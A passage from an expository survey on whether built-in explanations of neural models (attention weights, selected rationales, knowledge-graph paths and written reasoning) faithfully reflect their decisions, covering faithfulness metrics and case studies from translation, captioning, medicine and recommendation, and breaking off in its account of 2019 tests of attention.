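# Attention weights and reasoning paths as built-in explanations of AI decisions

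## What built-in explanations are and how faithfulness is judged

A built-in explanation is an output that an AI model produces as part of its own computation and that its designers present as the reason for its answer. A classifier of film reviews may show which words weighed most, a question-answering system may show a chain of facts, and a language model may write out its reasoning before it answers. These explanations matter because people in medicine, law and commerce increasingly act on answers from neural networks, which rely on a very large set of learned numbers that nobody can read directly. It is hard to establish whether a built-in explanation is accurate, even though it comes from the computation itself and so seems to need no second method to infer what happened.

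### One decision, four kinds of reason

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) opens with the example of a film review. Fifteen minutes in, the reviewer wonders whether to leave, sleep or keep watching, and at the end calls the film a waste of time. A neural network scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). In a heatmap of the network's attention weights, one number per word, "waste" stood out, and a reader would naturally conclude that this word produced the score.

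Other designs would justify the same verdict differently. Some models select a few words, perhaps "waste of time", and predict from those alone; the selected words are the rationale. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) gives a real example from beer reviews, in which the phrase about a "very pleasant ruby red-amber color" is the rationale for five stars for looks. A system with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities linked by named relations, could offer a graph path. In an invented example, this review contains "waste of time", which expresses disappointment, which counts as a negative opinion, though such systems mostly answer questions about people, places and things. A language model could write that the reviewer thought of leaving early and regretted staying, so the review is negative. This is written reasoning, also called a chain of thought.

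The forms differ in what they leave out. Attention weights score every word but don't show what the model took from it. A rationale omits most of the text. A graph path may rely on facts that are not in the review, and written reasoning is free text, so its form does not tie it to the input.

### How attention produces its weights

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) introduced attention to machine translation. Earlier systems had to encode a whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers). The new design kept a vector for each source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation.

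In a classifier the calculation runs as follows. An encoder, the part of the network that reads the text, turns the word at position t into a vector h_t. A small scoring function compares h_t with a query, which may be the encoded question in a question-answering task, and returns a score e_t. Where there is only one text and no question, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, the query is itself a learned vector or drops out of the formula. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the weights mix the vectors into one:

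α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

h = Σ_t α_t h_t

A final layer turns h into the prediction. For example, suppose the text is "what a waste" and each word's vector is a single number, with negative numbers moving the prediction towards negative.

| Word | Score e_t | exp(e_t) | Attention weight α_t | Content h_t | Contribution α_t h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0.5 | 0.057 |
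| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| waste | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | −3 | −2.531 |

The sum h is −2.47. If the final layer only maps h to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−h)), the output is about 0.08, a clear negative.

The last column matters more for an explanation than the fourth, because a word's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the content that the weight multiplies. If the content of "waste" were 0 instead of −3, the word would keep its weight of 0.844 but add nothing, and the output would be about 0.52. A heatmap of the attention weights would look the same in both cases. In real models, the encoder also mixes information between neighbouring words before attention acts, so the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from the words around it.

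### Choices that have no gradient

Softmax weights suit the standard way of training a neural network, which computes a gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to each parameter would reduce the error, and takes a small step that way. The weights change smoothly with the parameters, so the gradient can be computed through them. This doesn't work for discrete choices, such as whether to keep a word or which link in a graph to follow, because a tiny change in a parameter either leaves the choice the same or switches it, which gives training no gradient to follow.

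One way around the problem is to give each choice a probability and improve the average result. But calculating the exact average requires summing over every possible choice. The beer reviews used by Lei and colleagues averaged about 145 words, and a text of that length has 2^145 possible selections of words, more than 10^43. So the model uses reinforcement learning, sampling a few choices and learning from their results.

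Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The state is the situation at a given step, an action is one of the options available in that state, and the reward is a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action. For a word selector, the state is the text (and perhaps the choices already made), and the action is to keep or drop the next word. For the graph system in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (2017), the walk starts at the entity in the question, and the policy picks one labelled link per step based on the relation asked about and the path so far. A simple reward could be 1 for ending at the right entity and 0 otherwise.

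The classic training rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Write z for a sampled choice, x for the input, R(z) for the reward and p(z|x) for the probability under the policy. The expected reward is Σ_z R(z) p(z|x). Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters contains the gradient of p, and because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, one can rewrite it as

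∇E[R] = E[ R(z) ∇ log p(z|x) ].

Lei and colleagues derive the same formula for minimizing a loss instead of maximizing a reward. The right-hand side is an average over samples from the policy, so a few samples give a usable estimate, and the reward does not need to be differentiable.

The rule makes rewarded choices more probable. Suppose a selector has a 0.6 probability of keeping "waste", keeps it on this trial, and the prediction earns a reward of 1. If a single parameter sets that probability through the same S-shaped function as above, one update with a step size of 1 raises it to about 0.69. More generally, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the update raises the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns (total rewards) and lowers it for actions that lead to low returns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a variant that subtracts the expected return first.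 The lowering is easiest to see in this variant, because a worse-than-expected result counts as negative.

In a plain version of this training, the reward depends on the answer and, for the word selector, includes a penalty for long or scattered selections. Nobody marks the right words or the right path in advance, so a path that reaches the correct entity by coincidence gets the same reward as one that a person would accept as a reason.

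### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. One common technique, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model approximates the original, so their outputs can differ.

Built-in explanations are also called intrinsic or inherent. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a causal criterion, under which a component is intrinsic if it lies on the critical computation path, so that modifying it directly alters the output. Attention weights qualify because changing α_t changes h in the formula above. Selected words qualify if the predictor receives nothing else, and a graph path qualifies if its endpoint is the answer.

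Written reasoning is a less clear-cut case of a built-in explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes two sampling steps, in which the model generates reasoning r from the input x, then an answer from x and r together. The answer can depend on r, but x alone may have determined it. Gao and colleagues discuss other architectures in which a side channel similarly carries information around the interpretable part. They still class those designs as intrinsic, with some loss of fidelity. By that standard, written reasoning is also a built-in explanation, but its side channel is very wide because the model still has access to all of x when it generates the answer.

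The criterion is useful for sorting methods but only weakly guarantees accuracy, because it sets no minimum for how much the output must change and doesn't address whether people read the component correctly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof, by the same tests that post-hoc methods face. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) are more trusting of one design in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales. They treat a rationale as faithful by construction if the predictor receives only the selected words and the selector and predictor are independent. This design guarantees that the predictor used no other words, but it doesn't show why the selector, which read the whole text, chose these ones.

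### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. It is easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst outcome, worse than having no explanation.

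An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions. But the highlights would still be random, so they would not show how the model reached any answer.

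Human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness. A person who needs the explanation does not know how the model worked, and so can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Comparing an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as important does not measure faithfulness either, because agreement shows only that the model's stated reasons resemble human ones. *ERASER* reports this agreement separately from faithfulness.

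### Necessity, sufficiency and other proxies

What can be measured is how the answer responds when someone intervenes. Necessity is the degree to which removing or changing the part shown changes the answer. Sufficiency is the degree to which the part shown is enough, alone, to produce the same answer. DeYoung and colleagues turn both into simple differences. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

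comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r)

They call the necessity test comprehensiveness, and a high score on it is good. A low sufficiency score is good because it means little was lost.

Suppose the model gives the film review a 0.99 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.90 without the phrase "waste of time" and to 0.95 with only that phrase. The phrase is therefore nearly sufficient (a drop of 0.04) but hardly necessary (a drop of 0.09), perhaps because the remark about leaving the theatre is enough for the model to judge the review negative. Reasons often overlap like this, so a low necessity score alone does not show that the model ignored the phrase. Attention weights cover every word, so *ERASER* first keeps only the words with the highest weights. It keeps either as many words as human annotators mark on average for that dataset,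 or several fixed shares from 1% to 50%, averaging the scores over the shares. The choice of cut-off affects the score.

These measures are proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly and compare the explanation with it. Each test therefore depends on an assumption about how reasoning affects behaviour, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests then in use to three such assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that one model makes the same decisions on similar inputs only if it reasons about them alike. The third, which underlies removal tests, is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Language often violates this last assumption. In "not bad", for example, each word's contribution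 to the verdict depends on the other word.

Sun points out that removing words may take away useful context or produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. If the review now reads "what a", the answer may change because the input is odd rather than because the missing words were important.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested metrics that judge the faithfulness of plain-language explanations. They edited a model's knowledge to create versions that should give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, for example, one version should answer no because the capital is Berlin, and another because it is London. Each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other version, so it is known which explanation a metric should rate as more faithful. Across four such tasks, all seven metrics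 they tried often failed to beat a random baseline, which makes it risky to rely on a single score. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since explanations lose information by simplifying, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs give a more exact standard in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They call an explanation faithful for a stated set of interventions if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict in advance, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change the output. The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the intervention. For example, blanking out a word is valid for a model that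 saw many blanked-out words in training, but doubtful for one that saw none. The team designed its own language model to satisfy these conditions, but they apply to any model.

Madsen and colleagues require more before they call a model inherently interpretable. The variables in the explanation must take part in computing the output, which is close to the computation-path criterion, and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction. Their human-readable labels must also be accurate. A variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender could pass every numerical check and still mislead the reader.

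In "what a waste", the attention weight alone does not meet the agreement condition. The weight on "waste" is 0.844. Setting that word's term in the sum to zero moves h by 2.53. Deleting the word and letting the softmax share its weight between the other two moves h by 2.86, even if their vectors stay the same. The weight alone predicts neither change, though the first can be predicted from the weight and the word's content together. Written reasoning is even further from meeting the condition. It usually gives no number to compare with an observed change, and Madsen and colleagues argue that it fails at a more basic level because ordinary training does nothing to tie the text to the computation that produces the answer.

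## Models built to show attention weights, selected words or graph paths, 2014 to 2019

Researchers added attention to machine translation to improve poor results on long sentences, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio suspected that one fixed-length vector could not hold a long sentence, and their English-to-French results fit that suspicion. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the older design, which used such a vector, scored 17.82 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The design with attention scored 26.75. The older design's score dropped sharply as sentences grew longer, while the score with attention held steady even at 50 words or more.

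### Alignments in translation

A small network called the alignment model computes the weights. The team trained it together with the rest of the system. Before the system produces French word i, the alignment model compares the decoder's state (a vector that summarizes the translation so far) with the vector h_j of each English word j to give each word a score. Softmax then turns these scores into the weights α_ij. Translating ten English words into twelve French ones therefore produces 120 weights, which fit on a page as a grid of light and dark squares.

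Bahdanau and his co-authors had two reasons for treating the grid as an account of the translation. The first came from the formula. If α_ij is the probability that French word i translates English word j, the weighted sum is the average vector under those probabilities, and the weight reflects how important word j was in producing word i. The second was that the grids looked right. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further along, and then moved back one word at a time. For the French article "l'", the weight was spread over "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the article depends on the noun.

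The published evidence was four such grids, one for an arbitrary sentence and three for sentences drawn at random from the shorter test sentences without unknown words. The paper concluded that the alignments "agree well with our intuition", which is a finding about plausibility. It did not test whether changing the weights would change the translation. Because the encoder mixes in information from neighbouring words, a high weight on "Area" may also reflect "European" and "Economic".

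### Soft and hard attention over images

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied attention to image captioning. An image-recognition network divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid and produces a vector of 512 numbers for each of the 196 locations. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, then writes the caption one word at a time, computing new attention weights over the locations before each word.

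Xu and colleagues built two versions. Soft attention, as in translation, uses the weights to blend all 196 vectors into one. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities, samples a single location and passes on only that vector. Sampling blocks the gradient, so the team trained the hard version with a form of REINFORCE, with the log-probability of the human-written caption given the sampled locations as the reward. Such rewards vary a great deal from sample to sample, so to steady the training they subtracted a moving average of past rewards, added a bonus for spread-out probabilities, and used the weighted average instead of the sample for a random half of the images.

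A weight of 0.6 on a dog's head thus means that the head supplies 60% of the blend under soft attention, but that it has a 60% chance of supplying everything and a 40% chance of supplying nothing at this word under hard attention. Hard attention shuts out the other 195 locations at each step, but a caption word can still depend on parts of the picture that the map leaves dark. This is because the recurrent network computes its starting memory from the average of all 196 vectors, and the memory also retains information from locations sampled for earlier words.

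Two features of the soft version also affect how its maps should be read. The first is a training penalty that pushes the model towards giving every location the same total weight over the whole caption. The penalty improved the captions, but it means that a patch of background may receive weight partly because it has not had any yet. The second is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole blend at each word. The image contributes far less to the next word when the gate is 0.1 than when it is 0.9. The usual heatmap looks the same in both cases because it shows only the weights, which again differ from the contribution, here that of the whole image.

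Neither version was clearly more accurate. On the COCO dataset of about 83,000 images, hard attention scored 25.0 and soft attention 24.3 on a BLEU variant that counts matching phrases of up to four words. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions, soft attention scored higher.

Xu and colleagues argued that the maps made the system easier to interpret because they matched human intuition and, above all, because they helped people understand its mistakes. One faulty caption described a woman with a clock in her hand, and the map showed which part of the image had the most weight when the system produced the word "clock". Heatmaps are useful for this because they give an engineer a guess about what went wrong, which can be tested by covering the region and running the system again. A pathologist who sees the same kind of map over a tissue slide is more likely to need the guess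 to be correct already.

### From weight to contribution in RETAIN

In medicine, recurrent networks predicted better than older statistical models but gave doctors little to inspect. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) thought that ordinary attention would not solve this, because the vectors it weights have already passed through a recurrent network and no longer correspond to single entries in a patient's record. In their model, *RETAIN*, recurrent networks compute only the weights, and the model applies these to simple vectors that have not passed through a recurrent network.

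A patient's record is a sequence of visits. Visit j is a list x_j of zeros and ones, with one position for each of 615 groups of medical codes (diagnoses, medications and procedures). Each code k has a learned vector w_k that is the same for every patient, and a visit's vector is the sum of its codes' vectors. One recurrent network reads the visits from latest to earliest and produces a weight α_j for each visit, and softmax makes these weights sum to 1. A second network produces β_j, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that rescales each coordinate of the visit's vector separately. The model multiplies each visit's vector by α_j and β_j, adds up the results, and applies a final layer with weights W and a constant b.

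Because only sums and products follow the two sets of weights, the score splits exactly into one term per code per visit:

ω_jk = α_j W(β_j ⊙ w_k) x_jk

Here ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The score is the sum of all the terms plus b, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability of heart failure.

Choi and colleagues did not stop at α because, as they write, α alone shows which visit was influential "but not why". In an invented example where every vector is a single number, one visit has α = 0.7 and β = 0.5, with W = 1. The visit lists heart valve disease, with w = 2, and a drug against irregular heartbeat, with w = −1. The contributions are 0.7 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.70 and 0.7 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. Both codes belong to a visit with weight 0.7, but the first raises the predicted risk and the second lowers it.

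The team tested the model on records from Sutter Health, a Californian health system, with 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who developed heart failure above a random patient who did not. RETAIN scored 0.8705, so on this task its more readable design was about as accurate as a recurrent network without attention, which scored 0.8706. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, scored 0.7900.

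To illustrate the explanations, Choi and colleagues picked one patient from the test set, who had skin problems for some time and then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The codes for the skin problems contributed almost nothing to the predicted risk of 24.7%, and the codes for the heart problems contributed most of it. When they fed in the visits in reverse order, the risk fell to 9.0%. When they added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the original record, the risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%, and the drugs had negative contributions.

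These tests change the input, so they are stronger evidence than a heatmap that looks right, though they cover only one patient. They also show a limit of the formula. Adding the drugs lowered the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit too, because both recurrent networks read the drug codes and changed α and β. Because the formula holds those weights fixed, it doesn't predict the score the model would give if a code were missing, though it correctly divides up the score the model gave this record.

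The paper also interprets the lower risk as suggesting that proper medication can help the patient. The model can't support that conclusion because it learned from records of who took which drugs and who fell ill. A negative contribution reflects an association in those records, regardless of the drug's actual effect.

Researchers also built attention into game-playing agents. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) reviews several earlier examples and presents an agent for Atari games. The agent multiplies its internal picture of the screen by a mask, which gives each location a number between 0 and 1. Unlike attention weights in the strict sense, these numbers need not sum to 1. One mask serves the policy and another serves the agent's estimate of future reward. In the submarine game Seaquest,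 the policy mask covered the oxygen gauge when the agent steered up for air, and stopped covering it once the gauge was full. In Ms. Pac-Man, it covered the remaining cookies shortly before the agent moved towards them. These frames are persuasive, but they are selected examples and can be over-interpreted. When the second mask shrank along with the oxygen bar, Itaya and colleagues inferred that the agent had recognized oxygen as a source of points, but the mask would also have shrunk if it simply followed a bright bar on the screen.

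### Selecting words first and predicting second

With soft attention, every word stays in the mix, however small its weight. Lei and colleagues removed the unselected words altogether. Their selector reads the whole review and marks each word z_t = 1 (keep) or z_t = 0 (drop), and their predictor sees only what remains. They wanted justifications that a person could check, with medicine as their leading example, and they asked two things of a rationale: that it be short and coherent, and that it suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. The training cost for one review contains both demands:

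cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the error of a prediction made from the selected words alone. The second adds a penalty of λ₁ for each selected word. The third adds a penalty of λ₂ for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Suppose the selector keeps the three words "waste of time" in the middle of a review. The selection switches on once and off once, so the total penalty is 3λ₁ + 2λ₂. Three isolated words cause six switches and a penalty of 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. For beer reviews, the team tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the penalty is 0.0021 for the phrase and 0.0045 for the isolated words. The difference is over a quarter of their predictor's average squared error on full reviews, which was 0.0087 with ratings scaled from 0 to 1.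 The penalties therefore had a real influence on which words the selector kept, and a tidy phrase in the output is partly a result of λ₂.

Lei and colleagues built two selectors. The first decides on each word separately, given the text, and the second also considers its earlier choices. The predictor learns from an ordinary gradient and the selector from the REINFORCE-style update. Both selectors picked poor rationales in the first rounds of training but improved within a few passes through the data. The second generally learned faster, but the two reached similar results.

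Drinkers who like how a beer tastes also tend to like how it looks, and the correlation between ratings of different aspects in the beer data averaged 63.5%. With such data, words about taste can predict the rating for looks, and the training objective would not penalize selecting them. The team therefore kept, for each aspect, only the 80,000 to 90,000 or so reviews in which that rating differed most from what the other ratings would predict. The good results below depend in part on this filter, which requires knowing in advance which shortcuts to remove.

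The team evaluated the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it discussed. Precision is the percentage of selected words that fall in sentences about the right aspect. For each aspect, the methods selected about the same share of the text, 13 or 14% for appearance and 7% for the other two.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
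| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector that takes earlier choices into account | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The selector's precision was 7 to 16 points higher than attention's. But precision here means agreement with human labels, so the table ranks the methods by plausibility.

A second experiment came closer to testing sufficiency. The task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one on AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The score was mean average precision, which rises as the true matches move up the list. The system scored 53.0 with the full body of the question, 54.6 with the roughly 12% of words that the selector chose, and 60.0 with the question titles, which people had written as summaries. The selected words were therefore a better basis for the search than the full body, though worse than a human summary.

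*Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, credits Lei and colleagues with introducing this task and reports that a later model by Bastings and colleagues (2019) improved on their results. The later model replaced the REINFORCE-style training with random choices written as a smooth function of the parameters and separate noise. Ordinary gradients can pass through this function, which makes the selector easier to train.

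### Walking through a graph

A path through a knowledge graph seems to explain more than a set of highlighted words, because each link represents a relation and together the links form something like an argument. Earlier systems used random walks to collect such paths between pairs of entities, then trained a classifier to weigh them. In *DeepPath*, Xiong, Hoang and Wang (2017) say they were the first to use reinforcement learning to find the paths.

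DeepPath works on one relation at a time. For "plays in league", it trains on known pairs, such as the footballer Neymar and La Liga, and looks for chains of relations that connect them. One such chain is that a player plays for a team and the team plays in a league. The agent's state combines the vector of the current entity with the difference between that vector and the target's. Its possible actions are all the relations in the graph and their inverses, 400 in one of the two datasets. If the current entity has no link of the chosen kind, the agent stays where it is and is penalized for the step.

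When a walk succeeds, the reward is a weighted sum of three terms: 1 for reaching the target, plus 1 divided by the path's length, minus the average similarity between this path and those the agent has already found. The length term is 0.5 for a two-step path and 0.25 for a four-step path. With so many possible actions, trial and error alone found no useful paths, so the team first trained the agent to imitate paths from a conventional search. *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later objected that this trains an agent in situations it would seldom reach by its own choices.

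The paths then serve as yes-or-no features in a linear model that scores candidate answers. On the dataset NELL-995, DeepPath reached a mean average precision of 0.796, against 0.675 for the random-walk method. Over a set of relations, it used an average of 20 paths, while the older method used 137. A list of 20 is short enough for a person to read. Many of the paths make sense, such as inferring nationality from the country that contains the place of birth. Others are odd, such as one that infers a person's birthplace by going from the person to a university, then to another graduate of that university, and then to the city where that graduate was born. That path may improve predictions, but few people would accept it as a reason.

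DeepPath's state includes the target, so its walks connect two known entities and cannot search for an unknown answer. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer*, by Rajarshi Das and colleagues, introduced MINERVA, an agent that observes only the question and its current position, not the target. A recurrent network stores the path so far. The agent moves by following links from the current entity, including inverse links, which let it undo a wrong turn, and a link from the entity to itself, which lets it stop early. It receives a reward only at the end, if it has reached the correct entity. To find who shared a Nobel Peace Prize with Malala Yousafzai, such an agent can follow "won award" to the 2014 prize and then "awarded to" to Kailash Satyarthi.

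To answer a question, MINERVA keeps the 50 most probable partial paths at each step and ranks the entities at their ends by the probability of the path that led there. Entities that no path reaches come last. Because the same probability determines both the path and the answer, the two are more closely connected than under DeepPath's linear model. The MINERVA paper described the paths as an "interpretable provenance" for the predictions.

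Requiring the model to walk through the graph reduced accuracy slightly on NELL-995 and much more on FB15K-237, which is drawn from the Freebase knowledge graph. On NELL-995, the top-ranked answer was correct for 66.3% of questions, compared with 67.2% for ConvE, a method that compares vectors and produces no paths. On FB15K-237, the figures were 21.7% and 31.3%. Das and colleagues attributed this larger gap partly to questions with many valid answers, of which the test accepts only one, and partly to the graph, in which few types of path recur often enough to learn from.

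When the team removed the agent's memory of its earlier steps, accuracy on a dataset of family relations fell by 27 percentage points. The agent's choice of a link in the path evidently depends on the links before it, so a reader can't treat each step as a separate decision with its own reason.

### Recommending a product with a path

Customers may trust an online shop's recommendation more if it comes with a reason, and such paths can supply one. In *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019) criticized an earlier system that first chose products by comparing vectors and then looked for a path to each. They regarded those paths as post-hoc explanations, detached from the actual decision. In their method, Policy-Guided Path Reasoning (PGPR), the agent finds a product by following a path through the graph, so the path can serve as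 what they call a "genuine explanation".

The graph links customers, products, brands, categories and words from reviews. The state holds the customer, the current entity, and the previous entity and link. As in MINERVA, the agent may follow links backwards or stay where it is. The researchers limit it to three steps.

A recommender has no single right answer to reward. Xian and colleagues therefore first learned a vector for every entity and relation, and scored the match between customer u and product i as

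f(u, i) = ⟨u + r_purchase, i⟩ + b_i

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and b_i is a constant for the product. The soft reward for ending at product i is f(u, i) divided by the highest score of any product for that customer, or 0 if the score is negative. Ending anywhere other than at a product also earns 0.

PGPR also uses the vectors to choose which links to explore, because some entities have far too many. In the beauty section of Amazon, for example, the average customer had used about 800 different review words. For each customer, PGPR scores the available links by how well the entity at the far end matches that customer, and keeps at most 250. For a brand, the score compares the brand's vector with the customer's vector plus the vectors for "purchase" and "produced by". In tests on two of the datasets, keeping fewer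 links tended to give better recommendations.

After training, PGPR searches for paths step by step. On the beauty data, it keeps the 25 most probable first steps, the 5 most probable continuations of each, and the single most probable last step, which yields up to 125 paths. It multiplies the probabilities of a path's steps to get the probability of the path. If several paths lead to the same product, PGPR shows the most probable one. It then ranks the products by reward and recommends the top ten.

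The following example uses invented numbers. A customer has bought a shampoo, and the search returns three paths.

| Path from the customer | Step probabilities | Product of the three | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| bought shampoo → made by a brand → which makes a conditioner | 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.80 |
| mentioned "nourish" → word describes the conditioner → stay | 0.20, 0.15, 0.90 | 0.027 | 0.80 |
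| bought shampoo → others also bought a hair mask → stay | 0.40, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.90 |

For the conditioner, PGPR shows the path through the brand because it is more probable than the other path (0.060 versus 0.027). The customer reads, in effect, that the conditioner comes from the maker of the shampoo. The hair mask appears higher on the list because its reward is higher, at 0.90, even though its path is less probable than the conditioner's.

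The reward depends only on the customer and the product, so both paths to the conditioner score 0.80. Replacing one with the other would change the displayed reason but not the recommendation's rank. The path matters earlier, because a product that no path reaches cannot be recommended. On the beauty data, the search reached about 37 of some 12,000 products per customer. So the walk selects the candidates, and the comparison of vectors, which the authors had criticized as a basis for explanation, ranks them. The vectors also influence the walk through the pruning and the reward.

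Training also adjusts all the steps of a path based on the reward at its end. Suppose a path through the brand to the conditioner receives a reward of 0.80 when the agent's running estimate was 0.50. The difference of about 0.30 (slightly less for earlier steps, because of a small discount) makes all three steps more probable, whether or not this customer cares about brands.

Xian and colleagues tested PGPR on four sets of Amazon data, with 30% of purchases held out. The table compares PGPR with JRL, the strongest competing method they list, which uses images, text and ratings but shows no path. NDCG is higher when held-out purchases appear nearer the top of the ten recommendations. The hit ratio is the percentage of customers with at least one held-out purchase among the ten.

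| Dataset | NDCG, JRL | NDCG, PGPR | Hit ratio, JRL | Hit ratio, PGPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 5.38 | 5.59 | 16.77 | 16.89 |
| Clothing | 1.74 | 2.86 | 4.63 | 7.02 |
| Cell phones | 4.36 | 5.04 | 10.94 | 11.90 |
| Beauty | 4.40 | 5.45 | 12.78 | 14.40 |

PGPR has the best results throughout the table, by a wide margin on clothing and a narrow one on CDs. According to the paper's text, matching customers and products directly by their vectors, without any walk, did slightly better than PGPR, but the table omits that method. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence that the graph and its vectors help, but weaker evidence that searching for paths improves recommendations.

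Song, Duan and colleagues (2019) built a similar recommender, Ekar, at about the same time. They too wanted an alternative to existing explanations, and warned that those drawn from attention scores may not be trustworthy. Ekar's state contains the complete path. The reward is 1 for an item in the user's history, a learned score between 0 and 1 for any other item, and −1 if the path ends on something that is not an item. Ekar keeps 256 links per entity, chosen by how central the neighbouring entities are in the whole graph, so the selection is the same for every user, whereas PGPR prunes links separately for each customer.

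Song and colleagues also ran a comparison missing from the PGPR paper. They ranked the same search results once by the probability of the path and once by the learned score. On data from the music service Last.FM, the hit ratio was 0.220 by path and 0.248 by score, while the scoring model alone, with no walk, reached 0.243. Their film and book data showed the same pattern. Recommendations were less accurate when path probability set the order of the list. Ranking by score recovered the accuracy but made the path largely irrelevant to the order.

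Ekar's paths were also less varied than individual examples suggest. On the film data, 78.6% of them linked the user to the recommended film through another viewer who had watched both that film and one the user had watched. Another 15.4% connected two films through their country of origin, and only 2.3% through genre. A shared country is a fact in the graph, but it would justify recommending thousands of other films equally well. Song and colleagues hid random links during training to discourage the agent from repeating irrelevant paths that had happened to earn a reward early on. This raised the hit ratio on Last.FM from 0.135 to 0.220, but the comparison measured only accuracy, not whether the paths became better reasons.

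## The first tests of attention weights as explanations, 2019

Before 2019, the main evidence that attention weights explain predictions was heatmaps that looked right. Three papers that year tested the idea on text models by changing the weights or the input and recording the effect on the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. Neither expectation held reliably for the recurrent networks then in common use.

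### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace used ten datasets. In seven, the model chooses between two labels. Two of these contain film reviews (single sentences in SST, full reviews in IMDB). In three others, the model decides whether a tweet mentions a harmful drug reaction, whether a post is about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), or whether a news story covers business or world affairs (AG News). The remaining two of the seven use hospital discharge summaries to identify patients with diabetes and to tell acute from chronic anemia. Of the other three datasets, CNN and bAbI contain questions about a passage, and SNLI requires the model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

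The main model was a BiLSTM with an attention layer on top. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each position can contain information from every word. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes when one word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out is how much the output changes when the word is removed. The paper compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If there are no ties, a score of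 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%.

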